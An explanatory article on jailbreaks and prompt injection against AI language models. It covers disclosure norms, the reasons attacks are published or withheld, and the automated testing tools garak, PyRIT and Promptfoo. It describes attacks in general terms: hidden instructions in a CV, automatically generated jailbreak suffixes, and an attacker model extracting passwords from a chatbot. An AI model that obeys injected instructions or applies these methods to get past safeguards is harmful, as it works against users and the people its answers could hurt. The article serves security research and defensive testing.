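# Prompt injection testing tools and the disclosure of jailbreak research

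## Jailbreaks, prompt injection and the disclosure of software flaws

Developers of AI language models use safeguards to keep the models from giving harmful help. Some safeguards are part of the model itself, such as training it to refuse certain requests. Others are separate filters, called classifiers, that screen what users send and what the model returns. People outside the companies regularly find ways around these safeguards, and then have to decide whom to tell, how much to publish and when, and whether to release their testing software. The choice is hard because the details of an attack are dual-use, meaning that developers need them to block the attack but attackers can copy them. People in computer security have argued over the same choice for ordinary software since at least the early 1990s. AI researchers have borrowed many of the resulting customs, although the flaws they find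 differ from software flaws in several respects.

### Two kinds of attack

A jailbreak is an input that a user, acting as the attacker, uses to get a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. For example, if a homework assistant refuses to write whole essays and a student rewords the request until it writes one, the student has carried out a minor jailbreak.

In a prompt injection, someone other than the user hides instructions in material that the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them against the user's interest. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. One candidate's CV contains invisible text telling the model to approve it, and the model does.

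Not everyone uses the terms this way. The programmer Simon Willison, who coined "prompt injection", complained in a blog post that people keep using it when they mean jailbreaking (Willison, 2024). He defines prompt injection as an attack on an application that joins untrusted text to its developer's trusted instructions, and jailbreaking as an attempt to subvert the safety filters built into the model (definitions reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*). By these definitions, a user who types the untrusted text personally can also commit a prompt injection, and the hidden-text case is the "indirect" variety. Two standard catalogues of AI security risks, OWASP's Top 10 and MITRE's ATLAS, class jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, as Pillar Security points out in *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*.

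The most important consideration in disclosure is who could be hurt. A prompt injection flaw in an email assistant endangers that product's customers, much as an ordinary software flaw would. A jailbreak endangers people whom a user might harm with the model's answer, and they can't protect themselves by installing an update.

### How software flaws become public

*On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) adopts a definition of a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that lets someone violate an explicit or implicit security policy. People have long disagreed about what someone who finds a vulnerability should do. According to flyingpenguin's *The Beginning Wasn’t Full-Disclosure*, the programmer Wietse Venema defended full publication in 1992. A year later, he and Dan Farmer published a controversial paper on improving a site's security by breaking into it.

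Supporters of full disclosure, many of them on the mailing list Bugtraq, wanted finders to publish every technical detail, possibly including working attack code. According to *Vulnerability disclosure*, a personal blog post on the dispute, they argued that vendors fix flaws only under pressure and that people who run computer systems cannot defend against flaws they do not know about. Vendors often preferred silence until a patch was ready, since earlier notice exposes users to attack.

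The compromise is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the developer first and publishes after a fix or an agreed delay, called an embargo. Many people still use the older name, responsible disclosure. Microsoft began promoting the word "coordinated" in 2010, according to TechTarget's *What is a vulnerability disclosure and why is it important?*.

Much of the practice developed around the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has coordinated such reports since 1988. CERT/CC's *Why this guide* describes the process as a loop in which someone finds a flaw, then keeps asking what to do with the information and who else to tell, until the answers are "nothing" and "no one". In October 2000 the centre announced to the Bugtraq list that it would publish the flaws reported to it after 45 days, with or without a patch (CERT/CC (2000)). The rule still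 stands, though CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows earlier publication when attackers are already using a flaw and later publication when the remedy requires a change to a technical standard. The policy also explains that a shorter limit would not help, because a large organisation already finds 45 days hard to meet, and that without any dependable route to publication, finders often feel that they have to go public to make the vendor act.

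Someone who finds a flaw but cannot reach the vendor, or who has to deal with several vendors at once, can report it to CERT/CC. Its staff check the report and may decline it for low severity or lack of time. Otherwise, they contact the vendor and plan a public notice, following the sequence in CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*. Before publication, they inform anyone they trust who can help with a solution, often including vendors whose products turn out to be unaffected.

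The CVE catalogue, which the non-profit MITRE has run since 1999, gives each publicly known vulnerability its own number so that people can be sure they mean the same flaw. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) explain in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* that many vendors are "numbering authorities" that issue numbers for their own products, and that MITRE settles disputes. They add that reporting a flaw through proper channels helps to show the finder's good faith, which matters to anyone who fears a lawsuit. Bug bounties pay outsiders for reporting flaws under set rules, which work only if people can count flaws and tell them apart. The terms of one programme on HackerOne, a platform that hosts bounties, are typical: one vulnerability per report, money only for the first person to report it, and a single payment for several vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause.

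The best-known embargo is 90 days. It became well known through Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, much of it made by other companies. For over a decade before adopting the deadline, the team's researchers had let vendors set the timetable. According to Project Zero (2019), many fixes took more than six months and some never came. The record improved under the deadline, and by July 2025 the team had published only 95 of 2,131 flaws without a patch. Project Zero's current list, *Reporting Transparency*, includes a flaw in Apple's macOS that the team reported on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January 2027. Until then, the public sees only the vendor, the product and the dates.

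Disclosure deadlines are now getting shorter. Project Zero used to wait a further 30 days after a timely fix so that the patch could reach users. In November 2026 it dropped the extra month and announced deadlines of 60 days from 2 February 2027 and 30 days from 3 January 2028, as Help Net Security reported in *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026). Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers flaws that the company's own models find in other people's software. It sets deadlines of 30 days for serious flaws and 45 days for the rest, starting with reports made in January 2027. Both companies reason that AI has made it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw during the embargo. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes two such cases. The security analyst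 Himanshu Anand reported a flaw in an online shop and learned that ten people had reported it before him within six weeks. Another researcher negotiated a five-day embargo with the makers of Linux distributions, but it ended within hours because third parties had found and published the same class of flaw.

The researcher Marcus Hutchins, quoted in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, expects shorter deadlines to make software maintainers burn out and give up. The existing backlog supports his concern. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of the vulnerabilities. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) instead leaves timelines open-ended by default for flaws in other parties' software.

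### Why jailbreaks fit the scheme badly

AI companies tend to treat jailbreaks separately from software flaws. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which covers security flaws in its systems, excludes red teaming of its models, meaning deliberate attacks to find their weaknesses. Anthropic welcomes reports of jailbreaks, but at a different email address.

Jailbreaks are harder to confirm than typical software flaws because they work only some of the time. A typical software flaw is an error in code, and a second person can usually confirm it by repeating the steps. Models are probabilistic, and Cattell and colleagues observe that they lack distinct exploited and non-exploited states. The same input may fail several times and then succeed, so researchers report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in a test that get past the safeguards. Cattell and colleagues give the example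 of a spam filter. Everyone expects it to miss an occasional message, so a report of one missed message is of little use to the vendor, but a report of an easily repeated way round the filter is valuable. Other outputs are unacceptable to a developer even once, and someone has to judge where a given jailbreak falls between these extremes. Scales for rating the severity of jailbreaks are much newer than the common severity score for software, which dates from the mid-2000s.

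Repair is the larger difficulty. A programmer can often remove a software flaw by changing some code, while a flaw in a model may require retraining it, altering its architecture or narrowing its purpose. David C explains why prompt injection may never go away. In an SQL injection, a database runs text from a web form as if it were a command, and programmers can prevent this by keeping commands and data strictly separate. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. Blocking known phrases does not work either, because an attacker can reword an attack in endless ways. A filter that stops one published jailbreak may also let paraphrases through. A developer can make an attack harder or rarer without ever being able to declare it fixed, so an embargo that runs "until the fix" has no natural end. Outsiders also have trouble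 checking what the developer did, because most commercial models run on the company's own servers. Users cannot see which version they are using, and after a change they can no longer reproduce the original problem.

Researchers who find a jailbreak also have to decide whom to tell, since the same technique may work on models from many developers, who train similar systems on similar data. *ADVERSA* (2026) tested models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and describes jailbreaks that relied on broad, well-known ways of framing a request. Its author notified none of the three companies before publication because the techniques were, in the author's view, not specific to any one model and revealed no new technical vulnerability. That is a reasonable reading of the software custom, which concerns flaws in a particular product, but it leaves nobody responsible for a weakness that all the products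 share. Telling every developer also carries risks. Project Zero generally refuses to pass reports to third parties under embargo because it has seen this lead to leaks and slower patches. CERT/CC has long experience with cases that involve many vendors and now reviews reports of AI flaws that affect multiple platforms, as Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms* describes.

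Some developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone can download and run a copy. They can later release a version with better safeguards, but they cannot update or withdraw the copies people already have, and an attacker has good reason to keep an old one. Waiting longer to publish a flaw does not make those copies any less vulnerable.

### Whether publication helps attack or defence more

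AI researchers argued about whether to release whole models before they argued about whether to publish jailbreaks. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions of its text generator GPT-2 for fear of misuse and called the staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure". Its critics also drew on computer security, but to argue for quick publication. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked whether the comparison with computer security was sound. They argued that publication improves security when it helps defenders more than attackers, and that this balance differs from field to field.

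They first ask whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or from one another, in which case publication adds little. They then ask whether attackers could use what they read. Publication most helps people who can apply a finding but couldn't have made it themselves. They also ask whether defenders already knew of the problem, how many more people would work on it after publication, whether an effective fix exists, and how hard that fix would be to spread.

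Software flaws are well suited to disclosure. They are comparatively easy to find, so attackers may well know about them already, and a patch often takes only weeks, removes the flaw completely and reaches users automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a weakness in master-key systems that a researcher published in 2003, which could be fully fixed only by giving up master keys in each building. They argue that much of AI is closer to the locks than to software, because AI misuse often exploits ordinary social habits that nobody can patch, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will do net harm to security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than disclosure does in computer security.

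That conclusion does not fully apply to jailbreaks. The weak point is a digital system, and when the model runs on its developer's servers, one company can apply whatever fix it has for every user at once. This favours disclosure more than the telephone example does. But the fix is incomplete, which counts against disclosure, and when the weights have been downloaded, the case is close to that of the master keys. Ease of use is another reason against disclosure. Shevlane and Dafoe note that more people benefit from a finding when it takes little skill to apply, and copying a prompt that works takes almost none.

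Advocates of openness answer the same questions differently. Rowan Zellers and colleagues built Grover, a generator of fake news, to study the threat, and eventually released it in full. They argued that malicious actors could easily build their own generators and that defenders need to know an attack to prepare for it. Two master's students at Brown University reproduced GPT-2 to show that withholding it was futile. The legal scholar Peter Swire had argued earlier that flaws in open-source software are hard to keep secret and that knowledge of them prompts programmers to improve the code.

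Project Zero argues that withholding details of a flaw hurts defenders more than attackers, because attackers study each patch and work out the flaw anyway, while most defenders lack the resources to do the same. The team's experience also supports disclosure deadlines. Vendors were slow to repair flaws before there were deadlines, which is the best evidence that they respond to the prospect of publication. This evidence matters more where a fix is never complete, since a developer who could delay publication until the fix was complete could delay it forever. Project Zero also publishes sample attack code, partly because turning that code into a real attack takes substantial further work, but this reasoning applies less well to jailbreak prompts, which seldom need such work.

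Shevlane and Dafoe also concede that security is only one consideration. Open research advances science and lets outsiders see what AI laboratories are doing, and these benefits may outweigh a loss of security. However, they reject the common argument that publication is justified because another group will soon publish the same thing or because the literature already contains most of it. They say researchers should instead ask what decision would be best if the whole field adopted it.

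Researchers can also choose how much to publish, from the basic insight to the detailed results, the code or an easy-to-use tool, and each helps different people. *ADVERSA* names the general kinds of framing that worked but withholds the exact prompts, on the grounds that they would give attackers uplift, an ability beyond what existing tools allow, without a matching benefit to research. Researchers who want to replicate the work can ask the author for the full material.

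## What authors of attack papers disclose: the 2025 review of language-security research

Published papers are a good record of how researchers handle disclosure, because anyone can check whether they discuss the risks, release code and mention warning a developer. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) checked 80 papers on attacks against language technology and defences against them. About half did not discuss ethics, and none reported telling a developer before publication. The review appeared in TACL, a leading journal in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language.

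### What the reviewers counted

Lent and colleagues searched an archive of peer-reviewed NLP papers for the word "security" combined with the names of common types of attack. They took 60 papers from 2019 to 2023 and 20 from 2024. Of these 80, 33 concern adversarial attacks, which alter a model's input so that it makes mistakes, and 33 concern backdoors, hidden triggers that an attacker plants during training. The other 14 are about recovering private data from a model. To check their coverage, the reviewers estimated that the field's main venues had published about 200 security papers, including 70 of the 80 in the review.

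They recorded whether each paper's title and abstract presented an attack, a defence or both. They then looked for a discussion of ethics, any mention of possible misuse, a report of coordinated disclosure, and code that a reader could download. If a paper had no ethics section, they read the introduction, limitations and conclusion and searched the full text for telltale words, so they probably missed little. Their appendix lists the result for every paper, which gives these totals:

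| | Papers presenting an attack (50) | Papers presenting only a defence (30) | All papers (80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discussion of ethics | 23 | 18 | 41 |
| Mention of misuse | 23 | 7 | 30 |
| Usable code | 36 | 15 | 51 |
| Report of prior notice to a developer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Authors released attack code more often than defence code. Caution doesn't seem to explain most of the missing attack code, since 11 of the 14 attack papers without usable code never mention misuse. Five of the 29 papers without usable code, most of them on defences, link to an empty or dead repository.

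Lent and colleagues counted mentions of misuse, which is the closest figure they give for harm minimisation. They found that authors disagree about what the harms are. Some wrote that their work carried no risk, especially when they were proposing a defence, while another team warned that attackers could study its defence to get round it. In a few papers, researchers designed their experiments to reduce harm. One team planted fake personal records and tested whether its attack for extracting private data could recover them.

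None of the reviewed papers reported giving prior notice, but this is limited evidence about jailbreaks. The search terms did not include jailbreaks or prompt injection, and the reviewers excluded preprints, where much of the work on attacks first appears. Many of the papers attacked older models that anyone can download, such as Google's BERT, and their authors may have thought there was nobody to warn. Some may also have warned a company without mentioning it. Still, papers that attacked OpenAI's models did not report a warning either, and Lent and colleagues cite a paper outside their sample, by Nicholas Carlini and others, as proof that authors can do better. Carlini's team reported its finding to OpenAI, waited for the company to reduce the risk, and explained this in the paper.

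Lent and colleagues conclude that NLP researchers have not adopted the ethical norms of computer security. However, security researchers did not write much about ethics either. *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, 2026) found terms related to ethics in only 22.3% of the 2024 papers from the four leading security conferences. The two figures are not directly comparable, because many papers at those conferences concern subjects such as cryptography that raise fewer obvious ethical questions, but they make it doubtful that NLP researchers are unusually careless.

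### "White hat NLP"

In security, a white hat hacker works with the owner's permission, while a grey hat breaks in without permission but means to improve security. Lent and colleagues place most NLP security researchers closer to the grey hats, since no company has asked them to test its models and they rely only on their own consciences. They propose "white hat NLP", research that follows the best practices of both NLP and security.

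Lent and colleagues ask authors to consider harm when they design a study, including the harm of not doing the study, and to discuss it in the body of the paper. They say authors should contact the affected developer 60 to 90 days before any publication and state in the paper that they did so. If a downloadable model has no obvious owner, authors can post a notice on the site that hosts it or write to its creators. Lent and colleagues also want authors to release code where appropriate because they, like Project Zero, think secrecy hurts busy defenders more than attackers. In their view, authors who think their code is too dangerous to release should explain why and consider whether to publish the paper at all.

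The reviewers also want researchers to test more languages. English appears in 97% of the papers, but attackers can use less-studied languages to get past a model's safeguards. The reviewers advise consulting a language's speakers before testing it, so that their language is not used merely as a means of attack.

The advice on prior notice is hard to reconcile with reviewers' frequent expectation that authors test an attack on many models. Each additional developer means more personal correspondence, which researchers cannot automate as they can an experiment. Posting a preprint as soon as the results are ready also leaves no time for a 60-day wait.

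### How authors justify publishing hacking tools

Happe and Cito (2025), in *On the Ethics of Using LLMs for Offensive Security*, examined a related group of 16 papers on using language models to break into computer systems. The papers described 15 prototypes. Ethics came up in 13 of the 15 cases, though only one paper mentioned an ethics board.

Happe and Cito found that the most common justification, given in 60% of cases, was that defenders must prepare for attackers who use AI. In 20%, the authors argued that their prototype was not yet good enough for real attacks. Two papers cited evidence that attackers were already using language models, two presented the work as a continuation of existing tools or research, and two appealed to transparency. Only three papers gave concrete advice on detecting or repairing what the tool exploits, so most of the authors who said they were helping defenders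 offered no such advice.

Some of the justifications also fit poorly with the results. Singer and colleagues reported that models using their system fully succeeded in 5 of 10 simulated networks and partly succeeded in 9, but they wrote in their ethics section that the system's few attack capabilities limited the harm it could do. Happe and Cito recommend that authors make their results and ethics sections consistent.

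Happe and Cito think researchers should report specific flaws to the vendor first but may release general-purpose attack tools, as the security industry has long done. They have an interest in the question, since they wrote three of the 16 papers and released the code for all three. Their distinction is also harder to apply to jailbreaks, because a conventional attack tool has to find a flaw in each target, while a program that generates jailbreaks may produce text that works on several companies' models at once.

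### What authors can publish or withhold

Publishing everything is best for reproducibility. Other researchers can check the result and developers can test their safeguards against it, but attackers also get a working tool. This is the usual choice in the hacking literature, where ten of the 16 papers Happe and Cito reviewed came with full code. CyBench, one of these papers, introduced a set of hacking tasks and argued that withholding code can make a result impossible to reproduce, although releasing it doesn't guarantee reproducibility.

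An author can instead describe the method and leave out the prompts. This mainly stops people who could copy a prompt but not write one, and does less against skilled attackers, who can work from the description. It also prevents anyone else from running the same test, so readers cannot tell whether a high attack success rate comes from the general technique or from particular wording. Leaving out the model's answers instead is meant to keep dangerous information out of print. Others can still repeat the attack, but they have to trust the author's judgement that the answers were harmful and not just alarming nonsense.

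Sharing material on request, as *ADVERSA* does, keeps the work somewhat reproducible while keeping the material away from casual misusers. The author then has to decide which strangers to trust, and access may end when the author changes jobs or stops answering. Two of the 16 hacking papers did this. In one, Fang and colleagues claim to follow normal security practice by describing the method and withholding the code, but Happe and Cito reply that security researchers commonly publish such details once a vendor has had time to act.

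Notifying the developer before publication protects users in the meantime, provided that the developer can act on the warning. Notification takes time, and once the developer has blocked the attack, others may be unable to reproduce the result. Authors can limit this problem by also testing a downloadable model.

Content warnings and ethics statements do not make a paper's results harder to reproduce. A warning at the top of a paper prepares readers for offensive text but has no effect on attackers. An ethics statement is addressed mainly to reviewers and other researchers, unlike the disclaimers attached to released software. It protects people only if writing it leads the authors to change something, which is unlikely if they write it after finishing the work.

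In the best-known early example, Andy Zou, Zifan Wang, Zico Kolter and Matt Fredrikson told the companies hosting the closed models about their results before publishing *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* in July 2023, and then released the code. The paper describes a way to generate jailbreaks automatically as text added to the end of a request. In their ethics statement, they argued that the technique was simple, that similar ones had already been published, and that any dedicated team would have discovered it. They also argued that it did little additional harm for now because hand-written jailbreaks were already circulating widely, though they expected the risk to grow as models began to act on their own.

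They also expected the notice to stop some of their published examples from working, but said it was unclear whether anyone could fix the underlying weakness. A company could block the strings it had seen, but people with the code could generate more, so the notice gave some protection against copying from the paper and little against running the code. But the release let other researchers study the attack and build defences. Because the team had developed it on downloadable models, those researchers could repeat much of the work whatever the companies did.

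### What conferences require

Researchers need conferences to accept their papers, which gives the organisers some power over disclosure. According to Hantke and colleagues, USENIX Security was the first of the four leading security conferences to mention research ethics in its call for papers, in 2013. From 2022, conferences began setting up committees to examine ethically doubtful papers, partly because of a scandal over researchers who had deliberately submitted flawed code to the Linux project. These committees only advise, and the programme chairs make the final decision.

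USENIX Security made an ethics section compulsory for 2025. Many authors were unprepared, and Hantke and colleagues report a first-round rejection rate of over 20%, mainly because of missing sections. Several of the 20 researchers they interviewed warned that too many rules would encourage box-ticking, with authors getting a language model to write the section. USENIX kept the requirement for 2026 but has dropped it for 2027, and now only strongly encourages a discussion of ethics.

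The other three security conferences are the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, whose rules are in *IEEE Security and Privacy Symposium 2026*; ACM CCS, covered by its *Call for Papers*; and NDSS, which took submissions for its 2027 meeting during 2026. In machine learning, NeurIPS (2026) has a separate ethics review for papers that the programme committee flags, but the main reviews alone decide acceptance.

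| Conference | Ethics statement | Notice to developers | Code and other materials |
|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security 2026 | Compulsory | As soon as the authors find the flaw, unless they argue convincingly for a delay | Due at submission, or an explanation |
| IEEE S&P 2026 | Compulsory, but may consist of the word "None" | By the deadline for replying to reviewers, with rare exceptions | Strongly encouraged |
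| ACM CCS 2026 | Compulsory if the work raises ethical concerns | Follows the USENIX 2026 ethics policy | Due within three days of submission, or an explanation |
| NDSS 2027 | Optional | Authors should report or discuss a plan for high-impact flaws | Strongly encouraged after acceptance |
| NeurIPS | Authors must follow a code of ethics | According to the system owner's own procedures | Safeguards expected for models with a high risk of misuse |

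The rules on prior notice are stricter than the practice Lent and colleagues found, but they are written for flaws that a responsible party can repair. None specifies what counts as enough notice for a jailbreak that works on every major model. USENIX comes closest by advising researchers to consider a coordinating body when a flaw is widespread. The NeurIPS rule lets the developer set the terms, which could delay disclosure for a long time if the developer's procedures require it.

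Conferences also press authors to publish their code. USENIX warned that it would reject even accepted papers for 2026 if the authors withheld materials without a satisfactory reason. It accepts some reasons, including the risk that attackers will use a method before defences are in place. ACM CCS suggests redacted or partial materials in such cases. For 2027, USENIX asks authors to show reviewers in confidence what they cannot make public, if at all possible. This seems the best of these compromises for jailbreak papers, since reviewers can check the result without the prompts becoming public. IEEE S&P has added a requirement for 2027 that authors who present new attack tools discuss in detail how others could use them for harm.

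### Whether attackers already know

Authors often defend publication by arguing that attackers already know the technique or would soon discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that publication gives attackers little when this is true, but authors seldom show that it is. Only two of the papers that Happe and Cito studied cited evidence that attackers were already using language models, and that evidence does not show that attackers knew the specific technique in the paper.

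The argument also tends to treat all attackers as equally skilled. Zou and colleagues wrote that any dedicated team could find their method, but their code was also available to people without the time or expertise to do so. The point about hand-written jailbreaks was stronger because it concerned what ordinary users could already do.

Evidence from software does not settle the matter. Lent and colleagues argue for giving defenders code quickly, citing a 2022 report by the security company Rapid7 that attackers exploited more than half of the widely exploited vulnerabilities within a day of disclosure. But the figure does not separate attackers who already knew of a flaw from those who learned of it through the disclosure, and publication caused the second group's attacks.

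Authors should not publish the details of an attack just because attackers probably know them already. USENIX treats the chance of independent discovery as a reason to tell the developer immediately, since users are in danger while the developer is unaware. To justify publishing the attack code as well, authors have to meet Shevlane and Dafoe's test by showing that publication helps defenders more than it helps the attackers who did not already know.

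Authors could test the claim by running publicly available jailbreaks against the same models and comparing them with their own attack on effectiveness, cost and the skill required. A small difference would support full release, while a large one would make a better paper but weaken the case for releasing the code. Authors who emphasise a large improvement in their results cannot consistently deny it in their ethics section. Withholding code will also offer less protection as AI coding agents get better at rebuilding programs from written descriptions. Authors worried about a method would then have to consider withholding part of the description too.

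## How testing tools are released: garak and PyRIT

Many published attacks end up in software that anyone can run. Nvidia's garak and Microsoft's PyRIT are free programs that collect attacks and try them automatically on whichever model the user picks. A developer can use either one to find weaknesses before a product goes on sale, but an attacker can download the same program. Like researchers who publish attacks, the maintainers have to decide what to include, how soon, and with what warnings, but they do so for dozens of attacks at a time.

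Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) explain in *garak* that before such tools existed, testers relied on whatever code researchers had released, much of which needed heavy changes before it would run on another model. Testers learned techniques mainly from Twitter and Discord.

### What the software does

Derczynski and colleagues modelled garak on Nmap, a program that maps a computer network by sending out packets of data and analysing what comes back. garak sends text to a target and analyses the answers. The target can be a model on the user's own machine, a commercial model on the internet or a complete chatbot. Each "probe" contains test inputs designed to provoke one kind of failure, and can send thousands of them in a run. "Detectors" then mark each answer as a pass or a fail. At the end, garak saves a log of every input, answer and mark, a separate list of the failures, and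 a summary page that puts the most successful probes first.

PyRIT has similar parts under other names. *PyRIT* (Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues, 2024) describes six: datasets of test inputs, converters that reword or disguise them, targets, scorers that mark the answers, a memory that records everything, and orchestrators that combine the rest into an attack. In the simplest attacks, PyRIT sends an input and scores the answer. In more elaborate ones, a second language model acts as the attacker, reading each answer and writing the next message until it reaches the tester's goal. Lopez Munoz and colleagues tried this on Gandalf, a public game in which players try to persuade a chatbot to reveal a password. With GPT-4o as the attacker, PyRIT obtained the passwords for the first four of its ten levels.

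The main benefit of these tools is speed. When Microsoft released PyRIT in February 2024, it said its staff had used the tool to test one of its Copilot assistants, generating several thousand harmful prompts and scoring the answers within hours instead of weeks. It added that people still have to test by hand to find what the automated tests miss.

### What a success rate means

Because models are probabilistic, garak sends each prompt ten times by default, according to Nvidia's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*.

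If an attack succeeds in 2% of attempts, an attacker who tries 15 times has about a 26% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.98^15), and one who tries 100 times has about an 87% chance. A safeguard that stops 98% of attempts is therefore weak protection against someone who can keep trying. A tester who tries the attack only once will almost always conclude that it doesn't work.

An attack that fails in every test may still succeed occasionally. If a tester makes 300 attempts and none succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the true success rate is about 1%. At that rate, 300 straight failures would still happen about 5% of the time, and at higher rates they would be rarer. The bound is roughly three divided by the number of attempts. The tester therefore cannot rule out a rate of nearly 1%, at which an attacker with 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

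This calculation assumes the attempts are independent. If the tester sent 30 prompts ten times each, and the model gave almost the same answer to each prompt every time, the 300 attempts would provide little more evidence than 30 independent ones. The upper bound would then be nearly 10%. Either way, the bound applies only to the kinds of prompt tested, since another attack might work much more often.

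Small samples make comparisons between models unreliable too. Derczynski and colleagues had a small language model try to provoke toxic replies from seven others, in twenty conversations of five exchanges with each. A classifier marked 1.0% of GPT-3.5's replies as toxic and 2.9% of GPT-4's. With about 100 replies from each model, the gap is roughly two replies, too few to show that either model was safer.

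### When the judge is wrong

These figures also depend on correct marking, and a tool that produces thousands of answers has to mark them automatically. Some of garak's detectors only search for telltale phrases, so they can flag a harmless answer that contains one and miss a harmful answer that doesn't. Other detectors are trained classifiers, and PyRIT can also use a language model as the judge.

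Even a fairly good judge can badly distort a low success rate. Suppose an attack succeeds in 20 of 1,000 attempts, a true rate of 2%. If the judge correctly flags 16 of those successes (80%) and wrongly flags 3% of the 980 failures (about 29), the tool reports 45 successes. That is a rate of 4.5%, more than twice the true rate, and nearly two-thirds of the flagged answers are false alarms. If the developer then cuts the true rate tenfold, to 0.2%, the reported rate falls only to about 3.2%.

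Missed successes make the measured success rate too low. If a judge raises no false alarms but misses half of the real successes, 300 attempts with nothing flagged give an upper bound on the true rate of about 2% instead of 1%.

A tester can estimate both kinds of error by checking a sample of answers by hand, and then correct the result:

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (share of successes caught − false-alarm rate)

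In the example, this is (4.5 − 3) ÷ (80 − 3), or about 2%. But the correction needs a large sample, because small errors in the estimated false-alarm rate change the result substantially. If the tester's estimate were one percentage point too high, the result would be about 0.7%, and if it were one point too low, the result would be about 3.2%.

Derczynski and colleagues acknowledge that measurements of their detectors' accuracy are fragile, and that a precise figure may require people to label answers from each new model. They also say it would be pointless to treat garak's results as a benchmark. In garak's *FAQ*, the maintainers answer "No" when asked whether the results have scientific validity. They explain that a higher pass rate is better, but that comparing scores from different probes is not meaningful.

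A reported flaw in a model should meet a threshold of statistical validity, as Cattell and Ghosh (2024) argue. A percentage from garak's summary page is poor evidence by itself. The full log is much better because the developer can read the model's answers and repeat the test. But the log also contains every prompt that worked, so a researcher who attaches it to a public report publishes the attack.

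### Licences, warnings and owners

Nvidia distributes garak under the Apache 2.0 licence, and Microsoft distributes PyRIT under the MIT licence. Both are standard open-source licences that let anyone use, change and share the software for any purpose, including commercial ones, as long as they keep the required notices. Both also disclaim warranties and liability, which limits what users can claim from the toolmaker. Whether a toolmaker is liable to people whom a user harms is a separate matter for the courts.

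Neither licence requires users to have permission from the owner of the system they test. Derczynski and colleagues say in their paper that people should use garak only with proper authorisation, because it can affect working systems, and they advise care in reading its often toxic output. However, the introductory page of garak's code repository, which far more users are likely to see, had no such warning in late 2024. The equivalent page for Microsoft's Python Risk Identification Tool for generative AI (PyRIT) has rules for using Microsoft's trademarks but none about whose models people may test.

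A warning would be an easy way to inform the many honest users who do not realise that they need permission, although it would not stop an attacker. Companies that run a testing service on their own computers can also enforce a rule about permission. OpenAI's *Red teaming* tells customers to submit only code and other assets that they own or have express authorisation to test, and OpenAI can refuse service to anyone who breaks this rule. Nvidia cannot take back a copy of garak from someone who uses it without permission.

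Promptfoo, another popular testing tool, falls between the two. Its code is open source under the MIT licence, but by default the company's servers generate the attacks and grade the results, as Promptfoo explains in *Configuring Inference*. The user describes an application, and the service writes test inputs to suit it. This lets the company improve its attacks without publishing them and gives it a chance to notice misuse. But users have to send the company details of their systems, which some will not want to do.

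| | garak | PyRIT | Promptfoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Nvidia | Microsoft | OpenAI |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | MIT | MIT |
| Source of test inputs | Included in the download, with some probes that write new ones | Included in the download, with the option of a model that writes new ones | The company's servers by default |
| Judge | Phrase searches and classifiers | Rules, classifiers or a language model | The company's servers by default |

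Promptfoo was once independent, but the front page of its repository now describes it as part of OpenAI. When OpenAI announced the purchase, it said that more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies trusted Promptfoo's tools, and it promised to keep building the open-source project. OpenAI now owns a tool that many companies use to test its models and its competitors' models. Nvidia and Microsoft also release their own models. The open licences offer some protection against a conflict of interest, because outsiders can inspect the code and continue with their own version if an owner neglects it. However, outsiders cannot inspect what happens on Promptfoo's servers in the same way.

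### Which attacks the tools include

PyRIT's first release contained jailbreaks that Microsoft described as well known and publicly available. Some came from a website that collected them, and Lopez Munoz and colleagues thank its owner, Alex Albert, for permission to include them. His permission does not show that anyone had warned the developers of the affected models.

Some attacks reach the tools within months. Derczynski and colleagues' June 2024 paper on garak lists one that uses text invisible to the user, which Riley Goodside had demonstrated earlier that year. It also lists Zou and colleagues' 2023 method for generating jailbreaks automatically. PyRIT's October 2024 paper lists Skeleton Key, a jailbreak that Microsoft itself had made public in June. Other attacks take much longer. Suphi Cankurt's review *Garak*, updated in May 2026, lists GOAT among the tool's latest additions, about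 a year and a half after researchers at Meta published it.

Neither tool's paper sets out a waiting period. The differences probably depend more on how much programming an attack requires and whether anyone volunteers to do it. For example, a partnership with Stanford University brought two automated attacks into PyRIT. Both attacks were already public, but PyRIT made them much easier to run.

garak's maintainers ask anyone who wants to add a vulnerability to open an "issue" on GitHub, the site that hosts the code, with a description and example prompts. Because issues there are public, reporting a new attack this way amounts to full disclosure, though it does little harm if the attack is already in print. The maintainers could reduce this risk by asking contributors whether the attack is already public and, if not, whether they have told the developer.

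Users also have to decide whether to share their results. garak can upload them to the AI Vulnerability Database, an open archive run by a non-profit, but only if the user chooses to. garak also stores successful attempts on the user's machine and can use them to train its attack generator. An attacker could use this feature too and keep the results private.

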